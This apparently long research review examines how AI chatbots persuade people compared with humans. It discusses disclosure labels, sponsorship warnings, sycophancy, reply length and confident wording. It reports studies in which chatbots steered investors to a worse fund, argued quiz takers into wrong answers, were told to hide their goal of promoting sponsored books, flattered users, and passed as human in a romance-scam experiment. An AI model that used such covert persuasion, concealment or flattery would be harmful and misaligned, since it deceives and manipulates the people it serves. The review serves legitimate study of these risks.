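These results suggest that people comply with some requests because they become convinced that something is true or good for them, and with others because they feel they owe it to someone, have given their word or would be ashamed to refuse. Machines have done well at convincing people. Claude argued quiz takers into wrong answers, and chatbots argued investors into the worse fund. But machines that people recognise as machines have done badly when compliance depends on a sense of obligation, as when they ask a borrower to keep a promise or rely on a player to return a favour.

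The distinction also fits the European study, in which readers believed the AI as much as the human but felt slightly less inclined to return a favour. It also helps explain why trust and behaviour didn't match in the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-4, since believing that a partner is honest doesn't make someone feel obliged to be honest in return.

Charity is a harder case because donating seems to depend partly on obligation, yet the AI in the experiment by Hackenburg's team raised about three times as much extra money as professional canvassers did. But facts about what a donation achieves can persuade a donor, whereas a borrower who has missed a payment usually has little to learn about why they should pay. The openly disclosed LLM in the experiment by Maier's team didn't raise donations, but that wasn't its goal.

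Shame can also work in a machine's favour. The wish to avoid judgment makes it easier to lie to a machine, but it also leads shoppers to prefer chatbots when they buy embarrassing products (Roddel, 2025, *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying 'embarrassing' products online*). It may also make it easier to give in to a machine, which would help explain why people in the wilderness quiz backed down more often for the chatbot than for "Hugo". If so, a machine would have an advantage whenever pride keeps someone from changing their mind.

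The requests in all these studies differed in many ways besides whether they relied on belief or obligation, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would use the same LLM throughout, label it as human for half the participants and as AI for the rest, and have it ask some people in each group to accept a claim and others to keep a promise. If the explanation is right, the AI label should reduce kept promises much more than accepted claims.

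It would also mean that some hostile uses of AI depend more than others on hiding that it is an AI. A bank's chatbot can recommend a bad fund without hiding what it is, because the customer only has to believe the recommendation. A scammer who asks for money to help a friend in trouble needs the victim to feel obliged to a person. The LLM in the romance-scam experiment could ask for a favour as a friend would because participants thought it was human.

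## Does knowing it is a machine, or whom it serves, put people on guard?

The experiments that compare AI with human partners differ in what participants knew about the partner, and this limits what each can show about the AI label:

| What participants knew | Experiments | What comparing the AI with humans can show |
|---|---|---|
| They took the AI for a person (covert) | Romance scam | The effect of the AI's words and habits, with no AI label to help or hurt it |
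| They had to guess (undetermined) | Quiz, policy debates | The effect of the AI's words, mixed with the effect of whatever people guessed |
| They knew it was an AI (disclosed) | Fund choice, charity advice | The combined effect of words and label, as a customer would meet them |

None of these designs isolates the label effect. The undetermined design is common but the hardest to interpret, because people guess what they are talking to partly from how it writes. Moore and colleagues told participants only afterwards whether they had faced a person or o3, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) described every persuader, human or AI, as "an advisor".

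People who are told the truth about their conversation partner don't always believe it. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, only 60% of the human advisers believed they were advising a person, and the people they advised were just as doubtful.

### Identical words under different labels

Labeling a written policy argument as AI-generated seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. The messages moved support by almost 10 points out of 100 on average. The shift was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (margin of error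 about ±1.8 points), and no different from the shift with no label. Most people (92%) believed the label they saw.

The AI label may still carry a small penalty. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe the label, the gap between AI and human grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. They also chose policies on which few people hold firm views. And they described both sources as experts, which may have reassured people who would distrust an ordinary chatbot.

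*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that how an AI was labeled made no detectable difference in live conversation. In the study, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held, and GPT-4o tried to talk them out of it. Half were told they were talking to an AI, and the other half to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 under both labels. The "expert" label didn't explicitly mean a human, and 21% of the people who saw it suspected an AI, but excluding them didn't change the result.

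A similar experiment on COVID-19 found that an AI was about half as persuasive when people knew it was an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 debate a conspiracy theory with them. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine.

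Part of this gap may come from who was left in the sample. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their "human" partner was human, roughly a third of that group. They couldn't identify equally suspicious people in the AI group, so those people stayed in, and they may be hard to persuade however their partner is labelled. If a third of the AI group were like this and didn't change their minds at all, the others would have moved by about 10.4 points, and the gap would shrink from 5.9 points to 2.5, which is within the margin of error. That is a fairly extreme assumption, so some of the effect is probably real. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and that opinion of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment.

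An AI label can also make people more open to a message. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave people messages that contradicted their views on subjects such as vaccination and gun control. Readers felt more receptive when they thought the message came from an AI than from a social media influencer or an advocacy group. They also rated people on the other side of the gun debate more warmly (40.5 against 36.0 on a "feeling thermometer"). But influencers and advocacy groups have obvious agendas, so those labels may have put readers off more than the AI label attracted them. People can also feel receptive without changing their minds, and the researchers describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary.

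None of these messages was meant to cheat anyone. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* came closest, testing a misleading text about trickle-down economics. The text influenced people regardless of whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

### The sales call

The largest penalty for an AI label comes from the loan-renewal experiment that Choi's team cited, in which undisclosed AI callers matched proficient humans. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot before the conversation began, purchases fell by about 80%, a drop that would turn 20 sales into four.

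The calls followed a tight structure, so the chatbot's side of the conversation should have varied little. But customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, had much shorter calls, and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later in the call did less damage. Luo and colleagues report that hang-ups don't explain the result, but a customer who stays on the line and gives one-word answers also hears less of the pitch.

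The AI label made sales calls much less effective but barely affected policy arguments, perhaps mainly because the two audiences were not equally free to stop listening. Participants in online experiments are paid to read the message or finish the chat, so they hear the case whatever they think of its source. Someone who gets an unexpected sales call can hang up. The label may reduce people's willingness to hear an argument much more than it reduces how persuasive they find it once they have heard it.

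The technology has also changed since 2019. Even then, customers with experience of AI reacted less badly to the disclosure, and far more people have it now. The 80% figure is therefore probably too high for today's customers, though no newer experiment seems to have repeated the test.

### When the label adds nothing

Some labels fail because they tell people what they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive AI about one of 60 policies. The AI moved opinions by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout. The experiment was large enough to rule out a labeling effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

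Almost all participants who were shown the notice remembered it. But 98 to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a notice, said they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of the group without a notice even remembered seeing one. The experiment shows that the notice is redundant on an obvious chatbot. It can't show how people react to learning that a partner they would otherwise have taken for human is an AI, which Ballot's team and Luo's team tested.

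Labels do change beliefs when the content's origin is part of the evidence. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An image of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph. In contrast, the soundness of an argument for rent control doesn't depend on who wrote it, and readers can judge the argument for themselves.

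A news headline is more like the photograph, because readers usually have to take it on trust. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubt such headlines even when they are true or written by a human, because readers assume that AI did all the work. The label lowers belief in true and false headlines alike, so it makes people more cautious but no better at telling which headlines are true.

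People may also say they trust content less when it is labelled as AI-written, but still use it. One study described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* found that revealing an AI author made the source seem less competent but didn't change people's intention to use or share its advice. Similarly, in the investment experiments, people preferred a human adviser but followed the AI's advice just as closely. Good tests of such labels are scarce. The review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* found ten studies of AI disclosure in journalism, and few of them separated the effect of the notice from that of other information about who wrote the story.

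A company may be able to avoid the penalty for using AI just by putting an employee's name beside it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), customers of a large German savings bank received advice on investing in personal loans. They followed the advice more closely when a banker had the final say over the AI's recommendation than when it came from the AI alone. They followed the banker-approved advice no more closely when it was presented as purely human, so they didn't mind an AI being involved as long as a person was too. The bankers' involvement didn't reduce the quality of the advice, and customers gained from following it, but a bank with worse intentions could offer the same reassurance.

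### Labelling a sponsored book

People can know that an adviser is a machine without knowing whom it serves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested whether telling them helps. Francesco Salvi and two colleagues at Princeton asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books each person saw counted as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

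| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

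The last column shows the average score. A person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Talking to a chatbot had little effect on how often people chose sponsored books unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. When it was, the share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The true reduction could plausibly be as large as 12 points, or there could be none. About 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book at random, and even a 12-point reduction would remove less than a third of the chatbot's influence above that baseline. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran about three weeks apart, which makes this comparison a little weaker than one within a single experiment.

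The labels may have failed partly because they marked only the sponsored books, while the chatbots both praised those books and ran down the others, adding caveats or describing them in flat, unappealing terms. In the transcripts, these two tactics against the other books predicted that a reader would choose a sponsored book better than anything the chatbots said in its favour. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. But a reader who sees "Sponsored" on one book and discounts the praise for it may still accept the faint criticism of the four unlabelled books beside it.

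Participants also lost little by ignoring the labels. Because sponsorship was random, a sponsored book was no worse on average than any other, and people seemed equally happy with what they had chosen. Offered a dollar in place of the book, about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When Salvi's team then explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels. Apparently people learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. Perhaps they had read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and hadn't connected it with the way the chatbot talked to them.

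### Showing people the instructions

A more explicit notice worked better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same "AI-generated" card with added text saying that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion. The card also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The average shift in opinion fell from about 13 points to 6.3.

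People who saw this card looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but were hardly angrier. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no card. They also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it, which gives businesses good reason to avoid such a notice. The chatbot still shifted their views by 6 points after they had read its instructions.

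The card combined several pieces of information, so it isn't clear which one mattered. Knowing the direction of the bias seems to help, since the vaguer disclosure in the fund experiment, which didn't give the direction, had no detectable effect. But the book labels revealed what the chatbot was promoting and still had little effect. The instruction to conceal the goal may have alarmed people in a way that an ordinary "Sponsored" label doesn't. People may also find it easier to defend an opinion they already hold than to resist a recommendation for a book they have never heard of.

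Warnings about how a chatbot generally behaves seem to have less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices on a chatbot that flattered its users. A notice saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no effect. Explicit warnings about the flattery slightly lowered trust (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) but had limited effect on whether the advice swayed people.

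### Human advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure has a poor record with human advisers too. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates got worse.

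Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people more compliant. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advisers less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow their advice, because turning it down would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

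A chatbot might avoid both problems. Rejecting a chatbot's recommendation can't insult it, and the book-selling models used almost the same tactics with the labels as without them, although they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But a company that adjusts its chatbot to maximise sales could end up with one that compensates for the notice, as the human advisers did. No experiment described here compared disclosing and not disclosing the same conflict of interest for both a human and a chatbot.

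### Protection from what?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This notice probably does not protect people against persuasion when they have opened a shopping assistant or a banking chatbot. It could matter much more to someone who believes they are texting a new friend, but a criminal running a romance scam will not display it.

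Telling people that a chatbot is being used to sell them something is more useful than telling them only that it is a machine. A notice that names the product and the chatbot's instructions might weaken a sales pitch considerably, but only if the company that profits from the pitch describes them honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

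Putting people on guard against a chatbot helps them only if the chatbot is wrong. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct Americans' misconceptions about economics, with instructions to stay truthful. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. They argued back more, and their beliefs changed 28% less than those of people who saw no warning. Among people who had firmly held a misconception, the warning reduced the share who gave it up completely from 34% to 22%.

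## How much of the advantage comes from attention and tirelessness?

In the romance-scam experiment, the quiz and the policy debates, nobody told people they were talking to an AI, so most of the AI's advantage probably came from the conversation itself. One common explanation is responsiveness, meaning signs that a partner has listened, understood and cared. This fits with the scam participant's praise of the LLM as a good listener. Another is tirelessness, the ability to keep giving long, prompt and patient answers.

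Both explanations combine several things. An AI that seems attentive may be warm, or it may just agree with everything. One that seems tireless may do well because it gives more facts, sounds surer or replies faster. Researchers have varied some of these features and only observed others:

| Feature of the conversation | How researchers have studied it |
|---|---|
| Signs of listening | Varied in an AI's replies, but not against human rivals |
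| Warmth | Varied in an AI's replies, but not against human rivals |
| Agreement | Varied in an AI's replies, but not against human rivals |
| Amount of information | Varied against human rivals, but together with speed |
| Speed | Varied against human rivals, but together with length |
| Confidence | Correlations only |
| Persistence without fatigue | Not varied |

### Feeling heard

In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), AI-written replies made people feel more heard and better understood than human-written ones, but believing that a reply came from an AI reduced both feelings. Each participant had described a complex situation they were dealing with, and the researchers varied the label on the reply separately from its real author.

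When both kinds of reply were correctly labelled, people felt equally heard by the human and the AI, according to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The benefit of the AI's wording and the negative effect of its label roughly cancelled out. An openly labelled chatbot may therefore have no advantage left, while an AI that is mistaken for a person keeps the whole benefit of its wording.

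The label penalty is well established. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote every reply. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written. The penalty appeared across different reply lengths, delays and models, and came mainly from replies that expressed shared feelings and care. People also rated a "human" reply lower if they suspected, unprompted, that an AI had helped write it.

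The penalty for advice believed to come from an AI is probably small, at least for practical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated the same medical advice as more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) when they thought it came from a human rather than an AI.

People don't necessarily seek out the replies that make them feel most heard. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a reply from a human and one from ChatGPT, both truthfully labelled. In the first three experiments, where they imagined themselves in various situations, they chose the human 57 to 62% of the time but rated the AI replies they chose more highly.

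That advantage was much smaller against a more skilled group of people. In the second experiment, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, 40 each, and the AI led by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale of feeling heard. In the third, the human replies came from trained crisis responders or from online workers whose replies raters had judged highly empathic, and the AI led by 0.21 points. The situations and the AI's replies also changed between the two experiments, so human skill may not explain the whole drop. But the drop suggests that much of the AI's advantage is over people who aren't especially good at making others feel heard or aren't trying very hard.

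Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the research assistants had, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale. People felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort. This may be the best evidence that apparent effort matters, but it is only a correlation, because Wenger and colleagues didn't vary effort. Someone who likes a reply for other reasons may also assume it took more effort.

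None of these experiments asked people to do anything against their interests, so they can't show whether feeling heard makes people comply.

### Warmth

Warmth increases trust in a chatbot, but much less than competence does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately to minimal, medium or maximal. Each person in this group chatted with all nine combinations and rated them on seven-point scales.

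Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came from the step between minimal and medium. Warmth also made the chatbot seem more human, by 1.3 points, but competence had no clear effect on this.

The other participants met chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood what the person was going through, but didn't rise when it expressed the same feelings as the person. This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that the AI label hurt most when a reply claimed to share the person's feelings. People may reasonably accept that software can work out why they are upset but doubt that it is upset too.

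The comparison between warmth and competence depends on how much the instructions changed each one. A chatbot told to show minimal competence may be worse than almost any real partner, which would make competence look more important than it usually is. Participants also knew they were talking to an AI, and most were young adults with nothing at stake. Warmth may matter more when someone takes the AI for a friend. In the romance-scam experiment, the LLM's largest lead was in emotional trust.

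### Agreement

Some of what feels like attention may just be agreement. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

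Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or challenged what they had done. Those with the agreeable AI became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across this experiment and one with imagined conflicts, agreement also raised trust in the AI's ability by 6 to 8% and in its integrity by 6 to 9%, and made people about 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

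A friendly tone can't explain these effects. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers varied warmth and agreement separately. Agreement made people feel more in the right, but a warm, humanlike style made no detectable difference.

Another experiment, with 801 people, kept the AI's words the same but told some participants that a human had written them. On a seven-point scale, the human label raised trust in the writer's integrity by 1.09 points, more than agreement did (0.68). But the label had no detectable effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

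These experiments show that agreement causes trust, but they don't measure how much of an AI's lead over humans it explains, because an AI wrote all the replies. They compared an AI that agreed with the user to one that disapproved, so the effect might be smaller against a neutral partner. But models agree with people more than other people do, so agreement probably accounts for some of the trust gap in experiments that leave the AI free to agree, such as the charity experiment by Maier's team.

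Agreement doesn't explain the AI's advantage well in the quiz and the fund choice, because the AI had to push an assigned answer whatever the other person thought, and so often had to disagree. A scammer can use both agreement and persuasion, by agreeing with a victim for weeks and then asking for money.

### Length and speed

The best evidence on length and speed comes from debates run by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the first round, the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second. In the second round, the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. It wrote about 51 words per reply, took about 92 seconds, and only matched the coached debaters.

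It did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI, though its conversations were about as long, averaging 6.4 exchanges compared with 6.5. So longer conversations don't explain the unrestricted AI's advantage.

The unrestricted AI led ordinary online workers by 8.2 points. If limiting it to human length and speed would reduce that lead by 4.2 points, its advantages in length and speed together account for roughly half of the lead. The rest would have to come from other things, such as better arguments or wider knowledge. This estimate combines two rounds of the experiment, so it could easily be off by a point or two.

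The extra words also had diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and the restricted one roughly 330, estimated by multiplying words per reply by the number of exchanges. With almost six times as many words, the unrestricted AI moved people about 1.4 times as far, by around 14 points rather than 10.

Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. They think the AI won by delivering more information quickly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, supports the importance of information. It randomly assigned persuasion instructions to models and compared the number of factual claims in each conversation with how much people changed their views. Conversations with many factual claims were particularly persuasive.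 But an instruction that makes a model give more facts may also change its tone or the structure of its arguments, so the number of claims may not be the whole cause.

Coaching the debaters was a weak test of the same idea. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but weren't significantly more persuasive. That increase was only about 1.6 claims, though, so the expected benefit may have been too small to detect.

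An AI doesn't need long replies to outdo ordinary people. In the fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues told the chatbot to answer in no more than three short sentences. Its replies still tended to be longer than the human advisers', but they were much shorter than the 294-word replies in the debates. Even so, the chatbot misled more investors than lay advisers did.

No experiment described here isolates the effect of speed in live persuasion. Rubin and colleagues found that the label penalty held across different delays, but this doesn't show whether faster replies make people feel better supported. Some of their participants preferred waiting days or weeks for a human reply to getting an immediate one from a chatbot, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Speed may matter more for quick factual questions, such as those in the wilderness quiz, where the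 "chatbot" also replied faster than "Hugo".

### Confident wording in the quiz

Claude wrote about 70 words per quiz question, and the human persuaders wrote about 14. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, a later version of the quiz paper, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this and other differences in wording could explain Claude's lead.

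They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much a feature differs between AI and human persuaders and how strongly it predicts compliance after controlling for the type of persuader. Multiplying the two gives the "indirect effect", the part of the AI's lead that the feature would explain if it caused compliance. For example, Claude wrote about 622 more words than a human over the quiz, and each extra word was associated with about 0.0105 percentage points more compliance, so the indirect effect of length is 622 × 0.0105, or about 6.5 percentage points.

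That result was only borderline significant. When Liu and colleagues included length and four other features in the same model, the estimate for length fell to 4.8 points and was no longer significant. Only the share of words expressing extreme certainty, such as "completely" or "totally", remained significant, with an indirect effect of 1.4 points. Claude's total lead in this model was about 8 points.

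Length may matter as well as certainty. Its estimated effect is more than three times as large, but much less precise. The true figure for length could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 11 points, compared with a range of 0.7 to 2.7 points for certainty. On these figures, extreme words explain perhaps a sixth of Claude's lead, and length could explain most of it or none.

Mediation analysis can't prove that either feature caused anything, because the researchers randomly assigned partners but not the partners' words. A sceptical quiz taker may argue back and so draw longer replies from Claude, which would make length look less persuasive than it is. A persuader with a strong case may write "definitely" more often, and the quiz taker could then be responding to the strength of the case rather than to the word.

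DeepSeek's results also make certainty look less important, because it used extreme words more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Claude also used fewer cautious words, such as "maybe", than the human persuaders, but these had no clear relationship with compliance. The researchers only counted words, so they couldn't tell how a persuader used "totally" in a particular sentence. A much better test would be to give people the same arguments, randomly assigning whether the extreme words are included.

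### Better arguments in the fund experiment

The chatbots' advantage in the fund experiment didn't come from talking to investors more often. Greubel and colleagues found no significant difference in how many messages investors sent to AI and human advisers, and the most common number was one.

The chatbots stuck closer to the point. They mentioned fees, the only real difference between the two funds, in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for the human advisers. Lay advisers also made arguments about returns or performance in dozens of conversations, even though both funds tracked the same index. But the gap in success between AI and human advisers barely changed when the researchers accounted for the types of argument, and it didn't shrink when they accounted for word count, readability and measures of analytical or confident language.

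The researchers then asked GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each adviser was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The AI averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Each extra rating point was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor would pick the promoted fund, so the difference in ratings corresponds to about 10 percentage points in success rate. Accounting for the ratings cut the AI's lead from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, and the lead was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers also accounted for the language measures, the lead was 6.3 percentage points and significant.

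GPT-5 mini also powered the chatbots, so its ratings may have been biased towards its own style. Ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, were similar, which reduces this concern, though LLMs could share a bias towards one another's writing. A bigger problem is that the rating doesn't identify what made the advice persuasive. It could reflect clearer explanations, better organisation or just polish. Greubel and colleagues say their analysis doesn't identify the cause and that the AI label itself may have played a part, since investors knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

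### Persistence without fatigue

No experiment described here isolates tirelessness. The restricted AI in the debates comes closest, because it could no longer write a lot quickly, but it still never got bored or impatient. Researchers would need to vary fatigue, perhaps by comparing rested human persuaders with tired ones, or by making an AI's replies shorter and less careful over time.

The quiz gives some indirect evidence against fatigue as an explanation, at least in short conversations. The human persuaders were as persuasive at the end as at the start. If they had tired, Claude's lead should have grown from question to question, but it started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth.

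Quiz takers seem to have become warier of Claude because they noticed it arguing for wrong answers. Compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for wrong answers, but didn't fall significantly when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues also found that compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

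Claude's confident style may have made this worse. The researchers cite earlier work in which confident speakers seem more credible at first but can lose that advantage when their claims turn out to be false. According to an analysis by another LLM, Claude and DeepSeek also repeated the same rhetorical patterns much more than humans did, and people may have learned to recognise these patterns. An AI that can keep talking indefinitely gives people more chances to notice what it is doing.

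Humans can be the more persistent side, too, like the debt collectors who phoned borrowers more often than the AI did.

The quiz and the policy debates were short, so nobody had much time to tire. Stamina should matter more in a scam that takes weeks, especially when a human scammer is handling dozens of victims at once. The romance-scam experiment lasted a week, but its human and AI partners differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of stamina. Researchers could test this more directly by varying how many people each human partner texts at the same time. If the LLM's lead is small when the human texts one person and large when the human texts thirty, the lead comes mostly from the human's divided attention.

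## What do people assume about a machine's motives?

People may also lower their guard with a machine because, unlike a salesperson on commission or a con artist, it seems to gain nothing when they take its advice. Like algorithm appreciation, this assumption can't explain the romance-scam experiment, but it might help explain why investors who knew they were talking to a chatbot still let it steer them into the worse fund.

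### How listeners protect themselves

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for catching misinformation from others. Listeners learn from speakers, but their interests rarely match exactly and a speaker can sometimes gain by lying, so listeners need some protection.

This kind of vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also track where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive.

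People seem to check claims more carefully when the answer matters to them. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert's team, people learned invented facts such as "A Monishna is a star". If something distracted them while they were learning that a statement was false, they tended to remember it as true, which suggested that people believe first and doubt later. But people can't infer anything useful from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. Experiments with only pennies at stake may therefore make people look more gullible than they are.

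In this theory, listeners check the speaker's competence and goodwill, and whether the message fits what they already believe. A chatbot that people know to be a chatbot fares differently on each:

| Check | What the listener asks | How a fluent chatbot fares |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Does the speaker know about this? | Usually passes, because its answers are detailed and often right |
| Goodwill | Does the speaker want me to have the truth? | May escape the check, because it seems to want nothing |
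| Coherence | Does this fit what I already believe? | Faces the check, but only if the listener knows something about the subject |

To suspect deception, a listener has to think something like "she believes this is false, but she wants me to believe it". Someone who assumes that a machine wants nothing is unlikely to think this about it.

Goodwill also depends on the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can trust about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging every situation separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the speaker. A user who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot may still apply that impression when it starts recommending products.

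The coherence check is the only one that a machine can't avoid by seeming to have no motives. When a claim contradicts what listeners believe, they can reject it, change their minds or, if they trust the speaker and are confident in their own belief, work out whether to give up that trust or the belief. But a speaker can pass this check with a good argument, because listeners who accept the premises and see that the conclusion follows don't need to trust the speaker. A chatbot that argues well could therefore persuade people who doubt its motives.

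### Giving a machine a credit card number

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are accurate, impartial and without motives of their own. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested whether it affects what people reveal. The 160 online participants each looked for a plane ticket with help from a human or machine chat agent. After finding a flight, the agent asked for their credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to provide them.

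Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* reports that people were more willing to give their details to a machine than to a human. The preference was much stronger among those who agreed with statements expressing the machine heuristic, and those who didn't believe in the heuristic had no preference. Sundar suggests that believers expect machines not to gossip or intend to exploit their data.

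That pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence is limited. The researchers measured intentions, and people may be more careful with a real card. They also measured belief in the heuristic rather than assigning it at random, so believers may have differed in other ways, such as how often they shop online. And participants were judging whether an agent would keep a secret, which is different from judging whether its advice is honest.

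### Bad offers from a machine

People who think a machine has no selfish motives should also resent it less when it offers them a bad deal. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) compared how consumers respond to offers from an AI and from a human. When an offer was worse than expected, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI. Their example is a passenger who rides downtown and is then quoted three times the price for the trip home.

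When an offer was better than expected, however, people responded more favourably to a human. This reversal is the best evidence that motives are involved. People seem to have given the AI less blame for bad offers and less credit for good ones because they saw less selfishness or kindness behind its actions. If they simply liked or trusted machines more, they should have responded better to the AI's good offers too. Making the AI look more human led people to see stronger intentions in it, and they responded better to a good offer from a humanlike robot than from a machinelike one.

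Garvey and colleagues advise marketers to use AI for price rises, cancellations and rejections, and people for upgrades and rebates. They also call the reaction to bad offers a consumer "blind spot" and question whether exploiting it is ethical. In the ride example, the higher fare goes to a company that wants the money, even when an AI makes the offer.

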